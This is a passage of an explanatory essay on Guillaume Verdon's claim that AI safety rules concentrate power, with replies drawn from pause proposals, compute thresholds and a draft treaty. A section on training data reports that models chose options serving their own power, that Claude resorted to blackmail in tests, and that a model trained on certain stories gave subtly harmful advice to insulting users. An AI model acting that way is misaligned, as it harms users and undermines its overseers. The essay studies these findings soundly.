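# Guillaume Verdon's argument that AI safety regulation concentrates power, and the replies to it

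## Verdon, effective accelerationism and the rules proposed in 2023

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist and the founder of Extropic, which designs computer chips for AI. Under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, he also co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose members hold that faster technological progress is the right course for civilization. Verdon argues that fear of AI leads people to hand control of it to a few companies and governments, and that this concentration of power is among the gravest risks AI poses. Safety advocates, whom Verdon calls "doomers", think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want binding limits on it. They reply that limits on the largest AI projects can stay narrow, and that unrestricted development concentrates power more than such limits would. Most of them make this reply without naming Verdon.

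### Verdon and Extropic

Verdon grew up in Montreal and began in theoretical physics, studying black holes. He then took a doctorate in quantum machine learning, which runs learning algorithms on quantum computers, and worked on the subject at X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company. In an interview from the end of December 2023 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he recalls losing patience with quantum computing, whose machines need constant, resource-intensive correction of errors caused by noise. He quit, moved back in with his parents, spent about $100,000 on graphics chips and started building.

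The result was Extropic, which dates to 2022 according to *Beff Jezos*, a Deep Tech Week speaker biography. The company wants to build what Verdon calls a thermodynamic computer, hardware that uses the random fluctuations of matter for machine learning, whereas a quantum computer has to suppress them. In December 2023, it announced $14.1 million in early funding.

Verdon started the Beff Jezos account to try out ideas anonymously. It had about 50,000 followers when Forbes identified him as its owner in December 2023, mainly by comparing recordings of his talks with Beff's voice in online audio chats. Fortune (2023) soon described him as a leader of a movement that wants technological progress "at nearly any cost", though Verdon rejects the charge of recklessness.

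Verdon has a commercial interest in the dispute. His company, Extropic, hopes to sell an alternative to today's AI chips, and strict controls on AI hardware could shrink its market. He is open about the connection, and presents cheaper, denser computing that "can be everywhere" as a remedy for the centralization he fears. His interest is a reason to check his descriptions of particular rules against their texts, though it does not make his argument wrong.

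### The doctrine of e/acc

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's basic ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. (Bayeslord, Verdon's co-founder, was still anonymous at the end of 2023.) They start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, according to which matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and release it as heat. They conclude that futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, are exponentially more probable than others. They treat evolution as a special case of this principle, because living things are good at capturing energy and capture even more by making copies of themselves. They treat intelligence as another special case, because it helps an organism find resources.

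From there they move to society. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and a market directs resources to the useful ones. To explain why competition matters they borrow a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which in their version reads:

rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

A population cannot adapt if its members are all equally fit, because selection requires differences in fitness. Jezos and bayeslord therefore want many competing firms, cultures and forms of government. They distrust top-down control because planners work with crude models of a chaotic system and tend to eliminate variety to make the system manageable.

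The later steps of the argument have less support. Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences in a population under natural selection, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* extends it to companies and laws by analogy, without a derivation. A probable future is also not necessarily a good one. A reader made this point underneath the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the patient's nutrients would serve the ecosystem. Verdon supplies the missing premise when he tells Fridman that the process "is good and we should keep it going", which is a value judgment, not a result in physics. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he defended energy capture as a measure of progress because, unlike suffering, it is an objective quantity. His argument about power does not depend on any of this, since someone can fear an AI monopoly without having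 an opinion on entropy.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) opposed AI safety advocates from the start. In a March 2023 group discussion, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalls that the founders bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good and has put much effort into AI risk. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, among the prominent people in technology whose attention e/acc caught.

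### Training, inference and FLOP

Most of the rules at issue apply to building an AI model, not to its everyday use. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During a training run, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers using large amounts of text or other data until the model predicts that data well. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. A training run takes far more computation than a single inference, but popular models answer so many questions that most AI computation now goes to inference, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

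The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP (short for floating-point operations, after the format in which computers store fractions). For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. Regulators care about training computation because capability has tended to rise with it. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2023. They also warn that computation is only a rough proxy, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations and some small specialized models may be dangerous too.

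Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies. Verdon wants open models to stay close behind the best private ones, so that no single company dominates the technology.

### What safety advocates asked for in 2023

The first and best-known demand came on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter that more than 31,000 people eventually signed. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a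 moratorium if the laboratories would not do so quickly. It also called for new regulators and the tracking of large pools of computing power, but not for a pause on AI development in general. No leading laboratory paused its training as the letter asked.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in May 2023, calls for a halt to training models above a set size or capability until developers can show that such models are safe.

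"Pause" covered several different plans. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarizes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. They broadly agreed that in a successful pause, governments would ban models above roughly the scale of GPT-4, leave smaller ones alone or put them under an agency, and enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips. They disagreed on timing. Some wanted to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, some wanted to pause until a regulator was in place, and others wanted a total stop. Nobody defended a simple six-month pause. Chips would keep improving during it, so progress might jump suddenly when it ended, which is harder to manage than gradual change.

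Later that year Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others published a milder set of recommendations, and Fridman put four of them to Verdon. Independent auditors would get access to AI laboratories. Companies and governments would spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Developers would have to adopt safety measures if they found dangerous capabilities in their models, and would be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. None of these recommendations would cap the size of a training run, and Verdon was closer to them than his reputation suggests. He had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expected auditing firms to appear without a mandate, since customers would want proof of reliability. He called the spending figure arbitrary. He objected to close ties between the large companies and the government.

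By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 had directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, the security around their weights and the results of their safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, but real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and take longer. As of February 2024, no publicly known model had crossed the 10^26 threshold (Sastry et al., 2024).

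This was a duty to report, and developers did not need a license or anyone's approval to train a model. But Verdon told Fridman that the order put open-source language models under government control and meant that "everybody needs to register their GPU". The text of the order contradicts the second claim. Only a cluster with tens of thousands of the best chips of the day could reach the threshold, far more than a hobbyist's few graphics cards. A clause telling the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions "as needed" gave better grounds for concern, because the Secretary could lower the threshold as well as raise it.

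President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). A White House order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days. Officials are to decide which models the arrangement covers by testing the models' cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

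### The OpenAI board crisis

Verdon's favorite example of fragile control was the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A few weeks later Verdon told Fridman that "we almost lost OpenAI to this ideology", meaning the wish to slow AI down, and that a couple of board members had held enough power to bring the organization down. He compared the case with quantum computers. Engineers protect these by spreading each piece of information over many components, so that no single fault can destroy it, and an industry that depends on a few people lacks that protection.

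The episode is weak evidence about ideology. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and they did not mention AI safety. But the episode does support Verdon's narrower point that a handful of people could throw the leading AI company into chaos over a weekend.

### Why chips are a point of control

Verdon sees the same fragility in hardware. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. He says that whoever captures one link in this chain more or less captures the field.

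Researchers in compute governance, the regulation of AI through chips and data centers, see the same chain as a practical place to apply rules. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone can easily copy once they are public. A chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time, and its owner can cut that user off. Officials can also count chips and look up how fast each one runs to estimate the largest model a given cluster could train.

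Large clusters are hard to hide as well. Amazon announced one in 2023 with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A standard eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers need more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Buildings on that scale require permits and grid connections, and most are visible from above. There are also few suppliers to watch. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics chips, and in 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips.

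A regulator that knows where a data center is still may not know what is running inside it. Most data centers also do ordinary computing, so their owners would have to monitor customers and report on them, which would take away some of the customers' privacy. If developers learn to split a training run across many smaller sites, it will be even harder to detect.

Verdon would rather hold people responsible for what they do with a finished model. Sastry and colleagues also expect rules on use, but do not think such rules can prevent the worst harms. Running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, too few to track reliably, and liability law will not deter a thief or hostile state that obtains the weights. They are therefore interested in regulating the training run, which happens before there is a model to copy. They list the centralization of power among the risks of their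 own approach, and the first safeguard they propose is to exclude small-scale computing.

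## Verdon's case that fear of AI leads to tyranny

Verdon prefers rules on the use of AI because he distrusts what governments and large companies do when the public is afraid. He made his case in December 2023 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in remarks scattered over nearly three hours. Put in order, with the time of each remark in brackets, it goes like this:

1. People overweight frightening futures. Evolution favored ancestors who dwelt on danger, so people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe think mostly of bad outcomes and neglect the vast number of others (58:16).
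2. Frightened people give up control. Those who already want more regulation side with the safety advocates, because fear makes the public willing to hand power to the government (2:27:05).
3. The largest AI companies and the government then have a common interest. If they grow too close, they could form a "government backed AI cartel" with a monopoly on AI and absolute power over everyone else (39:47).
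4. A central controller is fragile. Even if good people run it at first, it becomes a target for anyone who wants to take it over (40:54), and whoever corrupts a few people at the top has corrupted the whole system (33:20 to 35:00).
5. The demand for safety has no stopping point. Authorities can always ask for another decimal place of certainty, until they have "full surveillance" of what everyone does (2:12:43).

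Verdon concludes that concentrating AI in very few hands would be "one of the biggest existential risks" (1:02:25). He most fears a combination of the government and the companies that control the flow of information, which might even persuade the public that AI never existed. He calls safety "the perfect cover" for centralizing power but adds that he is not accusing anyone of corruption yet, so his argument doesn't require any safety advocate to be insincere.

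Five months earlier, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had published a fuller version of the argument that relies much less on psychology. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal to license the developers of the most capable models. Many of the proposal's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore keep the public away from the models themselves and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The staff of a few licensed companies would keep full access and could use it to build the next models faster than anyone else. People who want power would then try to get jobs at those companies or on the licensing board, or steal the models' weights.

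Howard also gives a concrete reason to expect surveillance. In 2023 the world had more computing capacity in gaming machines than in AI, and the two use the same kind of chip. If gamers could pool their machines over the internet to train a large model, a government could enforce a limit on training only by watching personal computers. Engineers can check this claim about technology. Verdon's claim that the demand for safety never ends is harder to defend. Airlines and hospitals could always be safer too, but people stop paying for more safety when the next improvement costs too much. Verdon needs a reason why AI would be different, and the best one available is that some safety advocates fear extinction, which makes almost any sacrifice look small.

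### Why he fears people more than machines

Verdon thinks history gives more reason to fear concentrated power than a machine takeover. People with too much power have done horrible things many times, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, whereas fear of AI comes from films like *The Terminator*. He asks safety advocates to lay out the steps that would lead to disaster and give a probability for each. Very often, he says, he finds a step that is physically impossible or highly unlikely (1:03:23).

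He has two further reasons. He doubts that an AI could suddenly learn to control the physical world, because it would have to run experiments or demanding simulations, and physics sets a minimum on the resources needed to gain information (2:25:09). He also expects the market to tame AI, because companies keep running the models that people find useful. He compares this with the breeding of wolves into dogs (55:01).

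Verdon is right that history has many tyrants and no machine takeovers, but no machine was capable of a takeover until recently, so their absence is little evidence about the risk. The history of tyranny shows how rulers behave once nobody can check them. It doesn't show how often a safety rule leads to such rulers, which Verdon's argument depends on and which he doesn't estimate. He gave tyranny a "much higher likelihood" than takeover minutes after saying that civilization is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the odds of particular futures (1:00:40). The bias toward frightening futures also applies to his own prediction, since a dictatorship armed with AI is as frightening as a rogue machine.

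Few published replies name Verdon, and one of those few does not address this argument. In *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* (December 2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accuses Verdon of supporting actions that Verdon expects to kill everyone. Mowshowitz cites the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that he and Verdon agree on what would happen and disagree only on whether it would be terrible. A reader objected in the comments that Verdon does not expect extinction, because he trusts markets to produce friendly machines. Someone who rejects Verdon's values could still think an AI cartel likely, whoever is right about what those values are.

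### What fault tolerance requires

The comparison with quantum computers does a lot of work in Verdon's argument, and it has limits that he knows well as an engineer. The simplest error-correcting code stores one bit of information three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy goes wrong independently with probability p, the vote goes wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

The vote fails 2.8 percent of the time when p is 10 percent, but 64.8 percent of the time when p is 60 percent, which is worse than a single copy. Quantum codes are more complicated and need much better parts, but they also have a threshold. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that when the parts are too poor, "you're actually adding more errors than you remove" (1:29:03).

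By the same reasoning, having many AI developers makes the industry more robust only if most are reliable and they do not all fail together. Developers who buy the same chips and copy each other's methods may well fail together.

The comparison also covers only one kind of failure. If one of ten laboratories collapses, the other nine can carry on, and this is what Verdon means when he asks for fault-tolerant progress. Safety advocates worry about harm that a single laboratory could do by itself, and there a larger number makes things worse. If each of n developers independently has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

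1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 1 percent chance of releasing a harmful AI, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with ten developers and 63 percent with a hundred. Verdon argued in his June 2026 interview on Manifold that the remedy for a harmful AI is a better AI that strengthens whatever the harmful one attacks. His case for many developers therefore depends on defense keeping up with attack. That is plausible for computer break-ins, which owners can detect and repair, but much less plausible for irreversible harm.

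### Open models, competition and liability

Verdon proposes a "separation of AI and state" (40:54). As part of this, he wants open models to stay close behind the leading private ones, and every student and hobbyist to be able to study and improve them (43:09). He says wide access prevents a "neural tyranny" in which a few people use AI to oppress the rest (1:12:54). He would leave safety to liability and private audits. He argues that a company liable for its product will not build it on an unreliable model, so unreliable models will not sell (36:57). When Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information and manipulation, Verdon replied that this is why people need free speech.

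Howard would set similar limits on regulation but give the state a larger role. He supports rules on high-risk applications, and would require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it and, in some cases, to pass safety checks first.

A company can pay no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters least where the possible damage is greatest. Neither of them addresses this weakness of liability. Liability also depends on courts, which belong to the state, so the separation Verdon proposes cannot be complete. His proposal makes most sense as opposition to licenses and to alliances between governments and particular companies.

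The remedy also depends on no laboratory gaining a decisive lead. Verdon expects steady exponential growth with no sudden takeoff, and in 2023 he could point to Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral as new rivals to OpenAI. He conceded that AI currently tends toward centralization because a few places hold the data and computing power (1:07:09), but he expects cheaper, denser hardware like Extropic's to correct this.

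Some people share Verdon's worry about concentrated power but do not accept his remedy. One is Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who debated Verdon in the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Buterin's program, d/acc, calls for more careful acceleration, and one of its aims is to avoid the concentration of power.

### Whether fear of AI makes itself come true

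Verdon also objects to fear because he considers pessimism about the future "hyperstitious" (14:58), meaning that people who believe in a bad outcome make it more likely. He said on Manifold that when safety advocates tell him AI will kill everyone, he answers that this becomes much less likely if they stop thinking about it. Hyperstition covers several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

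Verdon claims that people who dwell on a danger end up creating it, as when scientists who fear a pandemic study dangerous viruses and one escapes from the laboratory. He likewise credits safety advocates with the AI boom. He argues that by vividly describing a machine as capable as a human, they convinced the heads of AI companies that it would make a fortune, and attracted gifted people who were obsessed with the idea. One of his interviewers added that Sam Altman has also given Yudkowsky some credit.

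This may well be true, but it only partly supports Verdon's argument. In his own account, the company heads acted on the belief that such a machine was possible and valuable, and optimists also spread that belief. Even if the warnings sped up AI development, they would not necessarily have made AI more dangerous once built.

He also appeals to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, which holds that a brain adjusts its predictions to fit the world and also acts to make the world fit its predictions. Verdon gives the example of a car going where the driver looks. But a driver who foresees a crash usually brakes. Warnings can likewise prompt precautions that prevent what they predict, and Verdon relies on this more than he admits. He praised the satellites that give warning of solar flares (47:06), and said he would support work on AI safety if nobody else were doing it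 (2:11:44). He calls his own message to safety advocates a "wake-up call". If talk of a bad future reliably brought it about, his talk of tyranny would do as much harm as their talk of extinction. The effect of a warning depends on how listeners respond, which no general law determines.

A different claim is that fear of AI leads people to accept a tyranny that ruins the future. This may be the more serious worry, but it is not a case of a belief coming true, because people would have feared a machine and the harm would come from a dictator. The claim repeats the five-step argument, and calling it "hyperstition" adds nothing.

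### What models learn from stories about AI

Fear of AI might also be self-fulfilling because models learn from what people write. If much of that writing describes treacherous machines, a model playing the role of an AI may imitate them. Researchers have tested this claim about training data, which is separate from Verdon's claims about human psychology.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other) when the stakes are high. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with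 two options each. One option was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own goals or power against its developers' wishes. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
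|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

So the text about AI that models are trained on affects how they behave. The evidence that gloomy writing makes them behave worse is weaker. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as the alarming kind, so removing the alarming text may not explain all of the improvement. Adding stories of bad AI had a small effect, and none in situations the stories did not cover. After post-training, which teaches a model to be helpful and safe, the model trained on these stories behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away, though bad examples added late in training had a lasting effect.

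The good examples helped far more, and their effect lasted through post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained model that had learned from them chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. These are small models answering simple questions, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind.

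Anthropic has reached a similar view of its own model, Claude, which resorted to blackmail in tests. According to Euronews (2026), the company believes the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. Researchers at Anthropic report that fictional stories about admirable AIs improved Claude's behavior, even in tests that looked nothing like the stories. This shows that such stories help, but it is weaker evidence that internet text caused the blackmail.

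Training on stories that don't mention AI can also change a model's behavior. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories about people, including 100 in which a helpful character reacts to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterward, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.3 percent without the extra training. It gave no harmful advice when the user stayed polite. Models picked up habits most readily from characters who resembled them, such as helpful ones. Warnings about AI are therefore only one of many possible sources of bad habits.

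None of this supports the advice to stop thinking about the danger. Removing discussion of AI from the training data helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well, and many of those examples show an AI considering a harmful act and deciding against it. Developers also choose their training data, so they can correct for alarming text without asking anyone to stop writing it.

### World government and a single AI

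By June 2026 Verdon was describing the threat to freedom in terms of inequality. The greatest danger, he said on Manifold, is "a huge gap in capabilities", because a country or company with far better AI could predict what others will do and so control them. When the host, the physicist Steve Hsu, asked what would happen if the safety advocates won, Verdon described a world government that takes over the leading laboratories and convinces people that they are not responsible enough to have AI. In this scenario, the government runs a single AI without rivals, which understands the public so well that it can "engineer consent for anything", and democracy becomes an illusion.

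Hsu then argued that controlling AI requires a world government, because if most countries restrict AI and one, say Singapore, keeps building it, Singapore wins. Whoever runs that government, he said, can control the rest of humanity. Verdon agreed and added that such power attracts people who want it for themselves. The authorities would have to watch "every ounce of compute", down to a person trying to build a computer in a basement.

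Verdon's argument is weakest where it moves from a single holdout to a world government. That step assumes that any country can build the most advanced AI by itself, but a country can't do so without the chips, which few companies make. A treaty among the countries that can build it might be enough. Verdon doubts that too. He said that if the United States and China agreed to a pause, they would secretly carry on because there is too much to gain. Together, his two objections imply that enforcement would either be too weak to prevent cheating or strong enough to bring tyranny. Inspectors could avoid both problems if they can detect the largest training runs without watching everyone else.

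Verdon has also moderated his position. He told Manifold that he had created Beff Jezos as a character who would take the opposite extreme to the prevailing view, whatever his own opinions were. He used to want no centralization, but his views "have evolved" and he now thinks some balance is important. He argues that because little information reaches the top of a large system, only a few simple instructions should come down from it. His model is the Federal Reserve, which makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. He would accept some regulation of AI on those terms, though he thinks nobody has yet proposed the right kind and prefers none for now. He also wants a counterpart to the Second Amendment, the American right to bear arms, that would protect private ownership of computing power. He said it would need to narrow the gap in computing power, but not to put a supercomputer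 in every basement.

A training threshold comes closer to this standard than Verdon's rhetoric suggests, because it is a single number set by a central authority and does not apply to anyone below it.

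## The reply that limits on frontier training can stay narrow

Safety advocates reply that a training threshold would restrict very few people. By 2025, developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4, according to the *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. A ban on training runs of that size would affect a few companies that can pay for thousands of chips. Students, hobbyists and most businesses could keep training smaller models and using the ones they already have.

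A halt also avoids Howard's objection to licensing, that a few approved companies would use their privileged access to pull further ahead. Under a halt nobody may build stronger models, so officials have no privileged access to grant. This argument works best for a simple ban above a single threshold, but the actual proposals are more complicated and reach further.

### What PauseAI would stop

PauseAI does not want governments to merge AI development into one project. It concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that a single organization would be easier to control, but argues that it would also be "a single point of failure", vulnerable to greed and stupidity. Verdon makes the same point with his comparison to quantum computers, though PauseAI does not mention him.

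In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed requiring a guarantee of safety before the training of any general AI model that has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is expected by its developers to be more capable than GPT-4. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The April 2026 version would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of any safe superhuman AI that is eventually built, or object to the values its developers gave it (PauseAI, 2026). This would spread control over many countries, but it would also give governments a say in an AI's values, and Verdon wants to keep AI and the state apart.

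Some parts of the proposal cover much more than the 10^25 threshold does. The capability condition has no minimum size, so it covers more and more small models as training improves. PauseAI would also require an international agency to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single Nvidia H100 chip can do in a day or two. A limit set there would affect students and hobbyists.

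PauseAI widened its demands further in response to critics. Nora Belrose, an opponent of a pause, warned that chips would keep improving while training was paused. If their performance for the price doubled every two and a half years, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a decade, and the whole improvement would arrive at once when the pause ended. PauseAI replied that it also supports a pause on relevant hardware improvements. It supports pausing work on relevant algorithms too, since better algorithms can make small models dangerous, but it admits that this would be harder to enforce. It proposes economic sanctions for countries that refuse to comply, and thinks military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases.

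### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at MIRI, wrote a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and its main rules depend on the size of a training run:

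| Training run | Time needed on 16 H100 chips | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Up to 7.3 days | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | 7.3 days to 2 years | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | More than 2 years | Banned |

The middle column explains the treaty's limit on chips. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s at a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Someone with the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would need two years to reach the banned range, even if the chips ran efficiently the whole time.

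Nobody would have to register a gaming computer, so Verdon's complaint about Biden's order would be wrong here too. But governments would make "reasonable efforts" to track sales of AI chips so that people could not secretly pool them. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

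The rules for the middle band are more intrusive. Tice and colleagues used four models in this band to study how stories about AI affect a model's behavior. Each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train by the rule of thumb. Under the treaty, the researchers would have had to show inspectors all their code and training data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The treaty's technical body could exempt work such as safety evaluations, but a small academic team would still depend on its decision.

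The ban begins below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the limit. People could still run these models, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they want a margin against better algorithms. They do not discuss the advantage this would give companies with strong private models, which could keep selling access to them while a newcomer could not legally train a model on the same scale. Open-weight models would reduce this advantage only to the extent that they were nearly as good as the private ones when the treaty took effect.

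### How better algorithms erode the limit

Each year, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues put the historical decline at a factor of three a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about six. If the factor is r, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will fit under 10^22 after

t = ln 100 / ln r

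years, which is 4.2 years at threefold progress and 2.6 at sixfold. Anyone with 16 chips could then train such a model in about a week, without approval.

Regulators could prevent this by lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters at the same rate, but the limit would soon cover ordinary computers. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware.

| Years until | Threefold progress | Sixfold progress |
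|---|---|---|
| A 10^24 capability fits under 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| The limit on unmonitored chips falls from 16 H100s to one | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The limit falls to the level of a home computer | 3.5 to 4.6 | 2.2 to 2.8 |

These figures depend on progress continuing at its past rate. A ban on large runs would probably slow it, since laboratories test many ideas at scale. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to the gain from about two years of normal progress.

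A government that adopts a threshold therefore has to let it become ineffective, lower it until it covers home computers, or slow the research that makes training cheaper. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### The limits on research

The treaty would restrict research into better ways of training general AI, training spread over many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways to make them. A technical division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and would have to stop anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

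To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Monitoring these groups would be far less than the "full surveillance" Verdon predicts, but it would still be surveillance of people for what they know, and most of them would have broken no law.

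Verdon fears that authorities will put whole branches of knowledge off limits, and the treaty largely supports that fear. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and expect the limits to be "somewhat broad within AI". The limits would affect Verdon's own work, because Extropic is trying to design more efficient AI chips. PauseAI would also consider limits on new kinds of hardware, and gives quantum computing, Verdon's former field, as an example.

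The precedents do not all favor the advocates. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produced it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. It might have had the chance in 1979, when a magazine planned to print the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also cite the American arms-export rules that held back private work on cryptography until 1996. The same techniques now protect ordinary banking and messaging, so Verdon could cite this example as easily as they do.

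Whether the limits stay narrow would also depend on who can change them. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the limit on chips or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore stop the other from permanently widening the rules, which is a real safeguard, but researchers and companies would have no vote.

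The treaty also assumes that existing models can't do much of the prohibited research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, models did not obviously seem capable enough. If they were, inspectors would have to check how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so governments that adopted the treaty today might need those measures from the start.

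### Whether enforcement would lead to tyranny

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Belrose argued that governments would probably never agree on a global pause, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. Another critic, Matthew Barnett, explained how this could happen. His argument gives a reason, missing from Verdon's, why a limited rule might grow, though neither he nor Belrose was discussing Verdon.

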